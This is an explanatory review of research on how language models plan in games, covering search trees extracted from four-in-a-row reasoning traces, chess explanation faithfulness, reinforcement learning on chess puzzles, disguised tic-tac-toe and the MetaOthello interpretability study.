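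### Search trees in ordinary reasoning traces

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models search without such training by having 27 general-purpose models play four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess or Go, and because psychologists had already studied how people plan in it.

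Every pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14 models, which include DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 convert each trace into a tree. For example, if a model wrote that it could play in the centre, that the opponent might reply on either side, and that a corner was another option, the tree would have two first moves, with two replies under the centre move. They told GPT-5 to leave out moves that the trace did not name. On 140 traces that a person also converted by hand, GPT-5 and the person agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on the entire tree in 75.0%. Most of the trees that did not match differed by a single move.

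The trees were shallow. For each model, the researchers took the depth of the longest line on each turn and averaged it over all turns. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. At a depth of one, the model names its own move but no reply, so a typical trace goes about as far as the opponent's next move. An earlier study estimated that people search 4 to 6 plies deep in the same game. That study inferred depth by fitting a planning model to people's moves, without any record of their thoughts, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in method.

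Models that wrote larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two reasoning settings with the same weights, searched more and won more at the higher setting. When Chen and colleagues separated the tree's breadth from its depth, the number of first moves considered predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), and depth added no detectable predictive power (p = 0.82). The null result for depth is weaker evidence than the effect of breadth, because there were so few models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

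### Which parts of the tree predict the move

A tree in the text may have no influence on the move. To find out how the models used theirs, Chen and colleagues wrote several formulas that predict a move from an extracted tree, then compared how well they fitted the models' actual choices. All of them evaluate a position $s$ with the same heuristic. When it is the language model's turn, the heuristic is

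$$h(s)=w_0\,(m_0-o_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,(C\,m_k-o_k)$$

The letter $m$ stands for the model's pieces and $o$ for the opponent's. The terms $m_0$ and $o_0$ measure how close those pieces are to the centre. The other terms count two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces and three pieces that could still become four in a row, as well as completed fours. The factor $C$ scales the patterns of the player whose turn it is, so it multiplies $m_k$ on the model's turn and $o_k$ on the opponent's. The researchers fitted $C$ and the weights $w$ to each language model's moves.

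The formulas differ in how they carry values back up the tree:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,B(s)$$

Here $B(s)$ is the highest value among the continuations of $s$ in the trace on the model's turn, and the lowest on the opponent's. A position that the trace follows no further simply has the value $h(s)$. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary minimax, which the researchers call the full-tree model. With $\gamma=0$, it is the myopic model, which judges each candidate by the position right after it and ignores everything deeper. They also fitted a version with $\gamma$ free to take any value between the two. In each case, the probability of choosing the candidate that leads to position $s_i$ is

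$$P(s_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

Suppose the position after move A scores 2, but a reply in the trace lowers the score to −2. The position after move B scores 1, and the reply to it lowers the score to 0. The full-tree model uses the scores after the replies, −2 and 0, and gives B a probability of 88%. The myopic model uses the scores before the replies, 2 and 1, and gives A 73%.

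The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the actual move, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. When $\gamma$ was free, its best value was close to zero for every language model. In the earlier study of people, the model with tree search predicted moves better.

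Both formulas did better than a third one that ignored the tree and scored every legal move with the heuristic, so the list of candidates in a trace gives some information about the choice. The list was most informative for models that considered only a few moves. These models seem to make much of the decision when they select which moves to consider.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general heuristic, in case the first had favoured the myopic model. The myopic model still beat the full-tree model every time, but the free value of $\gamma$ was no longer near zero for three of the 13. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high and medium settings, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These values aren't negligible. In the example with A and B, any $\gamma$ above one third switches the preference from A to B.

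The comparison may also be unfair to the full-tree model, because traces follow some candidate moves further than others. A candidate that the trace follows up to the opponent's reply gets its score from a board with one more enemy piece than the board used for a candidate the trace only names. If models analyse the moves they are about to play in more detail, minimax will give those moves lower scores. The factor $C$ can correct for part of this, but probably not all.

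A "myopic" model can still account for the opponent's reply without searching for it, by evaluating patterns on the board. For example, three enemy pieces with an open fourth square mean that the opponent can win next turn. A heuristic that gives this pattern a large negative weight will reject a move that leaves it on the board, just as a search one ply deeper would. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's patterns relative to their own won more games.

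### Cutting passages from the trace

The researchers then tested the effect of the text directly in three models. They removed some paragraphs from a trace, gave the model the shortened trace as its own reasoning, and had it choose again. They also removed the final decision from every version so the model couldn't just repeat it.

| Text removed, besides the final decision | Share of moves that changed, in the three models |
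|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the largest rejected candidate | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, with paragraphs naming only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies put back too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The third row is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move, and that the models were not simply choosing a move before writing and playing it regardless of the text. Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the effect comes from the shallow part of the analysis, with almost none from the deeper part.

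That conclusion depends on what the shallow paragraphs contain. Suppose the model follows a line for three plies in one paragraph, then writes in the next only that the first move looks strong. The researchers' rules count the second paragraph as shallow because it names no later move. Putting it back gives the model the verdict of the deeper analysis without the analysis itself, and the model can then make the same choice as before. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deep lines once it has a verdict. It doesn't show whether those lines shaped the verdict when the model first wrote it.

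A better test would keep the line of moves but change its result. The experimenter could edit the trace so that the opponent's reply wins, delete all later text, and let the model continue. A model that passes values back along the line to its first move should change its verdict on that move and usually choose another.

### What the visible traces leave out

The 14 models with complete traces are mostly open-weight, and all 27 models date from 2024 or 2025. The depth figures therefore describe models well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026. People outside the companies can't extend the analysis to those newer models using summaries of their reasoning, because a summary may leave out the abandoned lines that make up most of a search tree, which could make a deep search look shallow.

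Some indirect evidence on newer models comes from the lines of play they give in their answers. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could name a move in a chess puzzle and the best play that follows it. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake on the first move in 82.5% of 1,000 puzzles and throughout the line in 66.9%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 81.9% and 65.1%.

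These models can evidently write down several correct plies in a row, at least on familiar kinds of boards. But in about 16% of the puzzles, Gemini found an acceptable first move and then gave a line that contained a mistake. It may have chosen the move by pattern recognition and added the line afterwards, or searched well enough to find the move but not to foresee every reply.

### Whether an explanation reflects the decision

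An explanation written for a reader may be even less related to how the model chose its move than a reasoning trace is. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied such explanations in 200 chess endgame puzzles. Most of the main results are for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, which had to choose a move and explain it.

Parfenova removed every direct mention of the move from the explanation, then gave a reader model the position and the remaining text and asked it to guess the move. If the explanation contained the reasons for the move, the reader should be able to work it out. When GPT-4.1-mini read its own explanations, it recovered the explained move in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style of the explanation, and named the puzzle's correct solution in only 6% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B recovered the explained move in only 6% to 10%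 of cases.

On a subset of 50 puzzles, Parfenova checked how much of this came from the explanation. Llama named the explained move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation and 68.0% with the original one. Most of the explanation's effect came from naming the move.

The explanations used appropriate chess vocabulary, but mentioning a standard idea can make a move sound well-founded without making it better. In pawn endings, the chosen move could be recovered from 54.8% of explanations that mentioned an expected idea, such as a passed pawn, and from 25.9% of those that did not. The move was only slightly more likely to be correct when the explanation mentioned such an idea, at 14.0% against 11.1%.

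These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they may seem. Chess analysis consists largely of moves and squares, so the editing would remove much of the content of a genuine calculation. The readers were also poor players, and Llama often failed to return any usable move. A stronger player might have recovered more from the same text.

A second experiment tested whether explanations can change a model's choice of move. Qwen2.5-32B ranked all the legal moves in a position, with and without an explanation. When the explanation came from an unrelated puzzle, the share of positions with the correct move in the model's top three fell by 16 percentage points for brief explanations and 18 for calculation-style ones. Irrelevant text can therefore influence the choice. The pruning experiment should also be interpreted with caution, since a passage can affect a move without containing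 a sound reason for it.

### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

If ordinary models don't search well in writing, further training might teach them to. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved written reasoning in mathematics, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried it on chess in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* They trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position and the legal moves, and the model wrote its reasoning before its answer.

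The method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If four moves earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely.

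Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. One gave 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The other used the estimated chance of winning from the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, so a decent move got a higher reward than a blunder. The graded reward generally worked better, and the all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models. A likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so the formula makes every $A_i$ zero and the model learns nothing about chess from that position.

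Even with the graded reward, accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%. The models wrote orderly reasoning that went through candidate moves, but their evaluations were inconsistent over longer lines. Hwang and colleagues also tried training two models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became much more thorough, but accuracy levelled off at a similar point, and one model got worse.

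The researchers traced the problem to missing chess knowledge. Before any of this training, they gave the models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0.0%. Asked which of two moves was better, the versions tuned to follow instructions were right 52% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that can't apply $T$ even once can't build a tree, however many tokens it writes. (The test required the full position in standard notation, so a single slip anywhere counted as a failure.)

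This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly, because none of the models received the missing knowledge before reinforcement learning. *ChessArena* (2025) does teach chess knowledge first. It fine-tunes two 8-billion-parameter models on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected games, and then applies GRPO.

### Distilling search into explanations

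Bhaskar and colleagues instead supplied the chess knowledge by joining a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters to a Leela network. In the combined model, QUEEN, new attention layers let the language model read Leela's activations while it writes, so it does not have to reconstruct the board from text.

The language model first had to learn what those activations mean. The researchers trained the new layers on questions about the pieces on the board, then about legal moves and captures, and finally about the board after one to eight further moves. After training, the model answered questions about which pieces were on a future board with 99.97% accuracy, and about what those pieces could do with 96.07% accuracy. This is close to a working rule for updating the board after each move, although the activations come from a network built for chess.

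The researchers next fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, and after that on its own improved analysis. Each round of improvement went like this:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of those moves separately.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, including why two of the moves are worse.
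4. The researchers keep the explanation only if Stockfish finds its line better than the original one at the point where they first differ.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

This is AlphaZero's training cycle with text in place of numbers. A search one ply deep produces a better analysis than the model could write in one go, and the model learns to write that analysis directly. In each new round, the analysis of the later positions already reflects the results of earlier searches. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with one dip. Stockfish also helped more directly by supplying a good move whenever all three of the model's suggestions were mistakes.

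Much of the model's strength depends on Leela. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and stopped after the fine-tuning on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, the model lost all its games. It also lost every game when they kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board. This fits Hwang and colleagues' view that a model needs a usable representation of the board before training on reasoning can help.

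To check whether QUEEN was simply reading off Leela's preferred move and writing a justification for it, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. QUEEN and Leela chose different moves in 53.8% of them, which rules out exact copying. The test gives little evidence about sharp positions with only one good move, where following Leela would matter most.

The quality of QUEEN's prose is another reason for doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own explanations 3.61, though QUEEN is by far the stronger player. QUEEN's text sometimes describes tactical ideas that aren't on the board, so some of the prose can't be the reason for its good moves. Researchers could test how much the rest contributes by altering QUEEN's written analysis before it names a move.

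### Chess ratings in autumn 2026

To rate QUEEN and three general-purpose models, Bhaskar and colleagues had each play 32 games, four against each of eight engines with limited search. They report the results, published in October 2026, on the scale that Lichess uses for its players:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 2071 |
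| GPT-5.6 Luna, high reasoning effort | 1822 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |

Each rating is based on only 32 games and has a standard error of roughly 90 points, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain. The ratings also don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, the newer models on the Lichess leaderboard. The best of the general-purpose models they do cover is rated well above GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's 1755, though that figure comes from games against different opponents.

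Stockfish scored 2085 in this test when limited to 100 positions per move and 2597 when limited to 1,000. Gemini's rating falls between the two, but small chess networks reach similar ratings without a search program, so the rating doesn't imply that Gemini examines a few hundred positions per move.

### Google DeepMind's appeal to intuition

In February 2026, Google DeepMind said that its models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to play chess. The statement was made in connection with Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against one another.

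A model that searches in writing can examine far fewer positions than a conventional engine. The copies of Stockfish that Schultz and colleagues used examined at least 350,000 positions a second, while a 17,000-token reasoning trace has room for only 850 at 20 tokens per position. The model therefore has to discard nearly all legal moves without examining them, and it can do that only with learned judgement.

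A model can use intuition to choose candidate moves and still search among them, as AlphaZero does. Relying on intuition would conflict with search only if learned patterns also settled the final choice. The four-in-a-row results suggest that they do, but those results come from other companies' models and leave the role of deeper analysis unclear. GPT-5's chess results suggest a larger role for the written reasoning, since the model's average loss fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. If the text only put a first impression into words, longer reasoning would not have helped so much.

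Outside researchers can measure how Gemini's play changes with the reasoning setting, but they see only summaries of its reasoning text. Google, which has the complete traces, could extract the search trees, change the outcome of a line partway through a trace, and see whether Gemini still plays the same move.

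## Whether games that share an algorithm share circuits

The same search procedure can play many games. Plaat recalls that the programs he worked on for his thesis, for games such as chess, checkers and Othello, all joined a search function to an evaluation function. When one language model plays several such games, it is tempting to conclude that it has learned a single search and uses it for all of them. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

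- *The games:* one algorithm can solve both of them.
- *The computation:* the network has learned that algorithm.
- *The circuits:* the same components run the algorithm for both games.

AlphaZero shows that games can share an algorithm without sharing circuits. It uses the same Monte Carlo tree search for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess and Go networks have no weights in common, so they can't share a circuit. Ordinary code runs the search, so it is also unclear whether either network has learned to search. An article in Scientific American points out that AlphaZero could not competently play a game it had not learned, although its search procedure would work there too.

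A network can also solve a game with a different algorithm from the one an engine would use. In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one of several piles, and in the version discussed here, whoever takes the last stone loses. Minimax solves Nim, but so does a short calculation that writes the pile sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play, except when every remaining pile has one stone. Piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 001, 011, 101 and 111, with two, two and four 1s in the columns, so the player who moves first loses.

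In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had general-purpose language models play Nim from this position. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes against a minimax program and wrote about 700 tokens per move. That is too few to write out all 384 possible positions, so the model probably used the calculation. Its perfect play is therefore poor evidence that it has learned minimax.

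### Tic-tac-toe played with numbers

Sometimes two games have the same game tree and differ only in how they look. Suppose that two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, never the same one twice, and the first to hold three numbers that total 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise. To see why, put the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal totals 15:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
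|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

As *The Classification of Magic SET Squares* (2020) explains, the lines of the square match exactly the sets of three numbers that total 15. Claiming a number is the same as marking its square. If $\phi$ turns a tic-tac-toe position into the matching number position, every finished game has the same winner in both forms. Minimax then takes the same maximums and minimums all the way up the tree, so

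$$V(\phi(s))=V(s)$$

for every position $s$.

For example, suppose the first player claims 2, the second claims 5, and the first claims 8. If the second player now claims 6, they threaten to complete 15 with 4. The first player takes the 4, which blocks that threat and lets them complete 15 with either 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 3 (4 + 8 + 3). The second player can block only one of these. Claiming 4 instead of 6 loses in the same way, while any odd number leads to a draw.

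On the drawn board, the first player holds two opposite corners and the second holds the centre. Many people know that the second player should then take a side, not a corner. Minimax finds the equivalent move in both forms without a rule about corners. A player who has learned only the visual rule can't apply it to a list of numbers unless they notice the connection and draw the square.

People find the number form harder. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, had 90 students play against a computer until they drew ten games in a row. The students needed significantly more games with numbers than with a board or a third version based on coloured circles. To draw, they had to claim any two even numbers, which correspond to the corners of the board, on their first two turns. With numbers, more of them memorised a fixed sequence,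 such as 2 and then 4, without noticing that other even numbers would also work.

Each student then played a second version, and the researchers didn't mention any connection between the two. Only two of the six orders significantly changed how many games the students needed, and one of these made the second version harder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the students carried over habits of play, not the structure of the game. Prior experience may still help. In a study of 148 people, Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2026) found that a more abstract description of the number game was a better fit for people who knew tic-tac-toe.

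### Language models on disguised games

Rada and Lisý tested nine general-purpose models on five forms of tic-tac-toe. The first was the ordinary game. The second kept the board but removed the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. The third was the number game, and the fourth added 5 to every number, raising the winning total to 30. The fifth was the number game retold as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

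Each model played 100 games of each form against a minimax program. The table gives the percentage of moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good:

| Model | Ordinary | Name hidden | Numbers to 15 | Numbers to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
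| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

The students did worse at picking numbers that add up to 15 than at the ordinary game, but none of the models did. Rada and Lisý think this is because the magic square is a familiar puzzle. Only some of the smaller models showed large drops on the two less familiar forms. A player who relied entirely on memorised pictures of the board would have done much worse.

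The models might have recognised the game and used what they remembered about tic-tac-toe. To check, Rada and Lisý counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's summaries did so in 92% of cases with numbers to 15 and 26% with numbers to 30, but the model played equally well in both. In the river story, the summaries mentioned it slightly less often, in 19% of cases, but the share of optimal moves fell by 29 percentage points. Failure to recognise the game therefore doesn't explain that drop.

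Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that the models work out their moves instead of recalling them. The evidence is indirect, because a model can use its knowledge of tic-tac-toe without naming the game, and a summary can leave the name out. A more informative test would compare, within one form, the moves made when the model named the game with those made when it did not.

The models also wrote much more when the disguised game was harder to recognise. GPT-5.4 averaged about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 3,600 in the river story. The model may use some of this text to translate the story into a board, then play tic-tac-toe as usual. If so, the same components would choose the move in both games, but they could use either search or memorised patterns. The test also gives no evidence about what happens in a single forward pass, because all the models reasoned in writing.

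Without such a translation, a model may not treat two views of the same board alike. For example, the small tic-tac-toe model that Nagar and Tan trained often failed to choose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected boards.

Changing the rules is a different test, because it changes the game tree. *TTT-Bench* (2025) includes new tic-tac-toe-style games. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, found the winning move in 98% of the benchmark's positions from ordinary tic-tac-toe but 63% of those from one variant. A search engine could play the variant once given its rules, but many patterns learned from the ordinary game would no longer apply. However, the variant may be harder, and a shallow search would also do worse on a harder game.

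GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, but they won none of their 30 Connect Four games against an MCTS program. They made about ten moves on average before losing. Minimax solves both games, but perfect play in Connect Four lasts 41 plies, so the models may have a general search that is too shallow, or they may have no general search at all.

A general search must also apply the rules of whichever game it is given. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language, along with a position and a move. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the next position without error in 95.6% of cases on average, and in 85% for chess. Accuracy fell when models had to apply several moves in a row. So the model can use written rules to apply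 the update rule $T$ in many games, though this doesn't show that it uses $T$ to compare moves.

### MetaOthello

To learn whether two games share anything inside a network, researchers have to open one that plays both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with small transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT. They used four games:

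- *Classic* is ordinary Othello.
- *NoMidFlip* flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If a move traps four discs in a row, Classic flips all four and NoMidFlip flips two.
- *DelFlank* starts with the discs spread out and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. It removes trapped discs from the board instead of flipping them.
- *Iago* has the same rules as Classic, but with the move tokens scrambled, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

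Chawla and colleagues trained some models on 20 million random legal games of one kind and others on a mix of two kinds, with 20 million games of each. Nothing in the text told a mixed model which game it was seeing. They scored predictions with

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

where $P$ gives the correct probabilities for the next move, $Q$ the model's probabilities, and $U$ the same probability for every move. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect model scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98, including the mixed ones, so learning a second game cost very little accuracy.

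Chawla and colleagues then trained linear probes, separately for each game, to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Each probe gives 192 directions in the activations, three for each of the 64 squares. If a mixed model stores both boards in the same way, the two sets of directions should match. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank.

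Next, they looked for the rotation that best aligns one set of directions with the other. This raised the similarity between Classic and DelFlank above 0.90 in most layers. A rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to improve almost any match, so they repeated the calculation with shuffled probes. The similarity then reached about 0.68, well below the result for the real probes.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers changed its internal representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. Directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as those from the game's own probe, even for Classic and DelFlank.

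This is good evidence that the two boards overlap, but they need not be identical. Pushing along a direction with a similarity of 0.67 still moves the activations two-thirds as far along the correct one. Chawla and colleagues pushed strongly in all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary, so a partial match could have been enough.

### Choosing between two sets of rules

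Classic and NoMidFlip produce the same board until someone traps three or more discs in a line. After that, the same list of moves can lead to two different boards and still be legal in both games. The best prediction then combines the two:

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\text{ is legal in }g]}{\text{number of legal moves in }g}$$

Here $x$ is a possible next move, $s$ is the list of moves so far, and $P(g\mid s)$ is the probability that the list comes from game $g$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

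Suppose Classic has a probability of 0.6 and allows moves A and B, while NoMidFlip has a probability of 0.4 and allows B, C, D and E. Move A gets $0.6/2=0.3$, B gets $0.6/2+0.4/4=0.4$, and C, D and E each get $0.4/4=0.1$. To make this prediction, the model needs information about both boards and about which game is more likely.

Chawla and colleagues found that the model stores the two games' boards separately only where they differ. The more often a square differed between the games, the more the model's directions for that square differed. By the last layer, how often a square differed explained 95% of the variation in how much its directions differed. The directions for "empty" were almost the same, since the same squares are always occupied in both games.

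They traced the choice between the games to the middle of the network:

1. Layers 1 to 3 contain only a weak signal about which game is being played.
2. The MLP in layer 4 makes this signal about five times stronger. It adds information almost exclusively about squares where the two boards differ.
3. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on, and the MLP in that layer processes it further.

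When the researchers switched components off one at a time, the layer-4 MLP had the largest effect on the signal. In layer 5, one attention head had about ten times the effect of the next strongest.

They also pushed this circuit towards one game or the other, using move lists that fitted both. Among moves legal in exactly one game, Classic's moves received 48% of the probability without a push, 68% with a push towards Classic, and 1% with a push towards NoMidFlip. Doing the same to the second-strongest head in layer 5 had no effect. The circuit therefore influences which rules the model applies, although the push towards Classic had a much smaller effect.

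Switching the circuit off lowered the probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most predictions therefore depend little on this circuit, as one would expect if the two games share the rest of the model. A direct test of sharing would switch off the components that compute the board and check whether predictions for both games get worse.

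The model trained on Classic and DelFlank chooses between the games earlier. DelFlank usually allows many more moves, so a random DelFlank game rarely stays legal in Classic for long. Of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves and only 19 after ten. A longer move list that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from Classic, and the model treats it as a Classic game. On these lists, the Classic probe was about 99% accurate in layer 5 and the DelFlank probe about 67%.

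Pushing this model towards DelFlank worked in layers 2 and 3 but not in layer 5. A push in layer 2 also raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy in layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, so it partly restored a board that the model had stopped tracking. Even in networks of the same design, the way two games share the layers depends on how often the task requires both boards.

These findings come from one network size, equal mixes of two games, and a single training run per model. A general-purpose model learns many more games, in very unequal amounts, so it may organise them differently.

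### A shared structure need not be a shared circuit

Iago is the closest match to the number game. Iago is Othello with different tokens, and for a network that learns only from move lists, the number game would likewise be tic-tac-toe with different tokens, because move lists don't include the rule about totals.

In the mixed Classic–Iago model, the two probes had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. The best rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. The researchers then found a single rotation for the activations in all layers. When they applied it in any of the first seven layers while the model read a Classic game, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9 on those moves, far worse than guessing.

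Chawla and colleagues describe this as a shared abstract structure, and the result supports that description, but it doesn't show that the same components process both games. A similarity near zero means the model stores the two boards in almost perpendicular directions, so it could have two copies of the same circuit, one for each game. In that case, the rotation would move the activations from one copy to the other, and the second copy would finish the calculation.

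In an earlier study, *mOthello* (2024), Hua, Yun and Pavlick also kept the rules of Othello and changed the vocabulary, training models on games written in several artificial languages. According to Chawla and colleagues' summary, the representations aligned across languages only when the languages shared some "anchor tokens". This fits the Iago result if "aligned" means matched directly, because the Classic and Iago boards didn't match directly either. A few tokens with the same meaning in both games may lead a model to store both boards in the same directions.

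Work on separately trained networks shows why a match after rotation is not enough. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for the smallest part of a network's activations that a task requires, which it calls a core. Keeping only the core preserves performance, and removing it reduces performance to about chance.

Schiffman trained three small transformers to predict the next state of a random process with four states. The networks started from different random weights and ended up with very different ones. In each, he found a core of three dimensions out of 64. The cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions, but after a linear change of coordinates they matched with a correlation of about 0.99. The networks had learned equivalent computations, but they could not share components because they were separate.

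He found something similar in six general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb, and reversing it reversed the choice. This is evidence that separately trained language models can learn the same internal solution to a simple grammatical task. Choosing a chess move takes far more steps, so the result may not extend to chess.

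### Different ways to do the same sum

In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With 53 hours, 40 plus 20 is 7, because 60 is one full turn plus 7. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on such sums. At first they memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new sums. Much later, their accuracy on new sums suddenly rose, a change known as grokking.

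The same network can therefore give the same answers to the training sums by two different algorithms. Early in training it recalls stored answers, and later it uses a method that works for any sum. Testing it only on the training sums would not show which one it is using.

The general method uses rotation. The network represents a number $a$ by the angle

$$\theta_k(a)=\frac{2\pi k a}{53}$$

and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The whole number $k$ sets how far the angle turns for each step. With $k=1$, the numbers 40 and 20 become 40/53 and 20/53 of a turn, which add up to one full turn and 7/53. With $k=5$, they become 200/53 and 100/53 of a turn, which leave 35/53 after removing the full turns. That is where the network represents 7, since $5\times 7=35$.

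There are 26 different rotations of this kind, and one is enough in principle. Each of Schiffman's three networks used several, and the rotations differed between networks. All three learned broadly the same algorithm, but the details differ, because a component that takes angles for $k=1$ would give the wrong answer if given angles for $k=5$.

With further training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, so the other dimensions held redundant versions of the same calculation. This kind of redundancy could make a shared circuit hard to detect, because switching off a component used for two games may not worsen performance on either.

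### From shared boards to shared search

MetaOthello shows that one network can represent two games in largely the same way and switch between their rules. It doesn't show that the games share a search process, because the training games consisted of random legal moves, like Othello-GPT's main training games, and predicting such moves doesn't require learning which ones win.

The Classic–NoMidFlip model holds information about two different boards at once, an ability that a search would need. But both are possible current boards under different rules, not future boards that follow from different moves.

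The multi-game transformer of Schultz and colleagues is a better candidate because it plays to win and uses one set of weights for chess, Connect Four and Hex. Their study did not trace the circuits that choose its moves.

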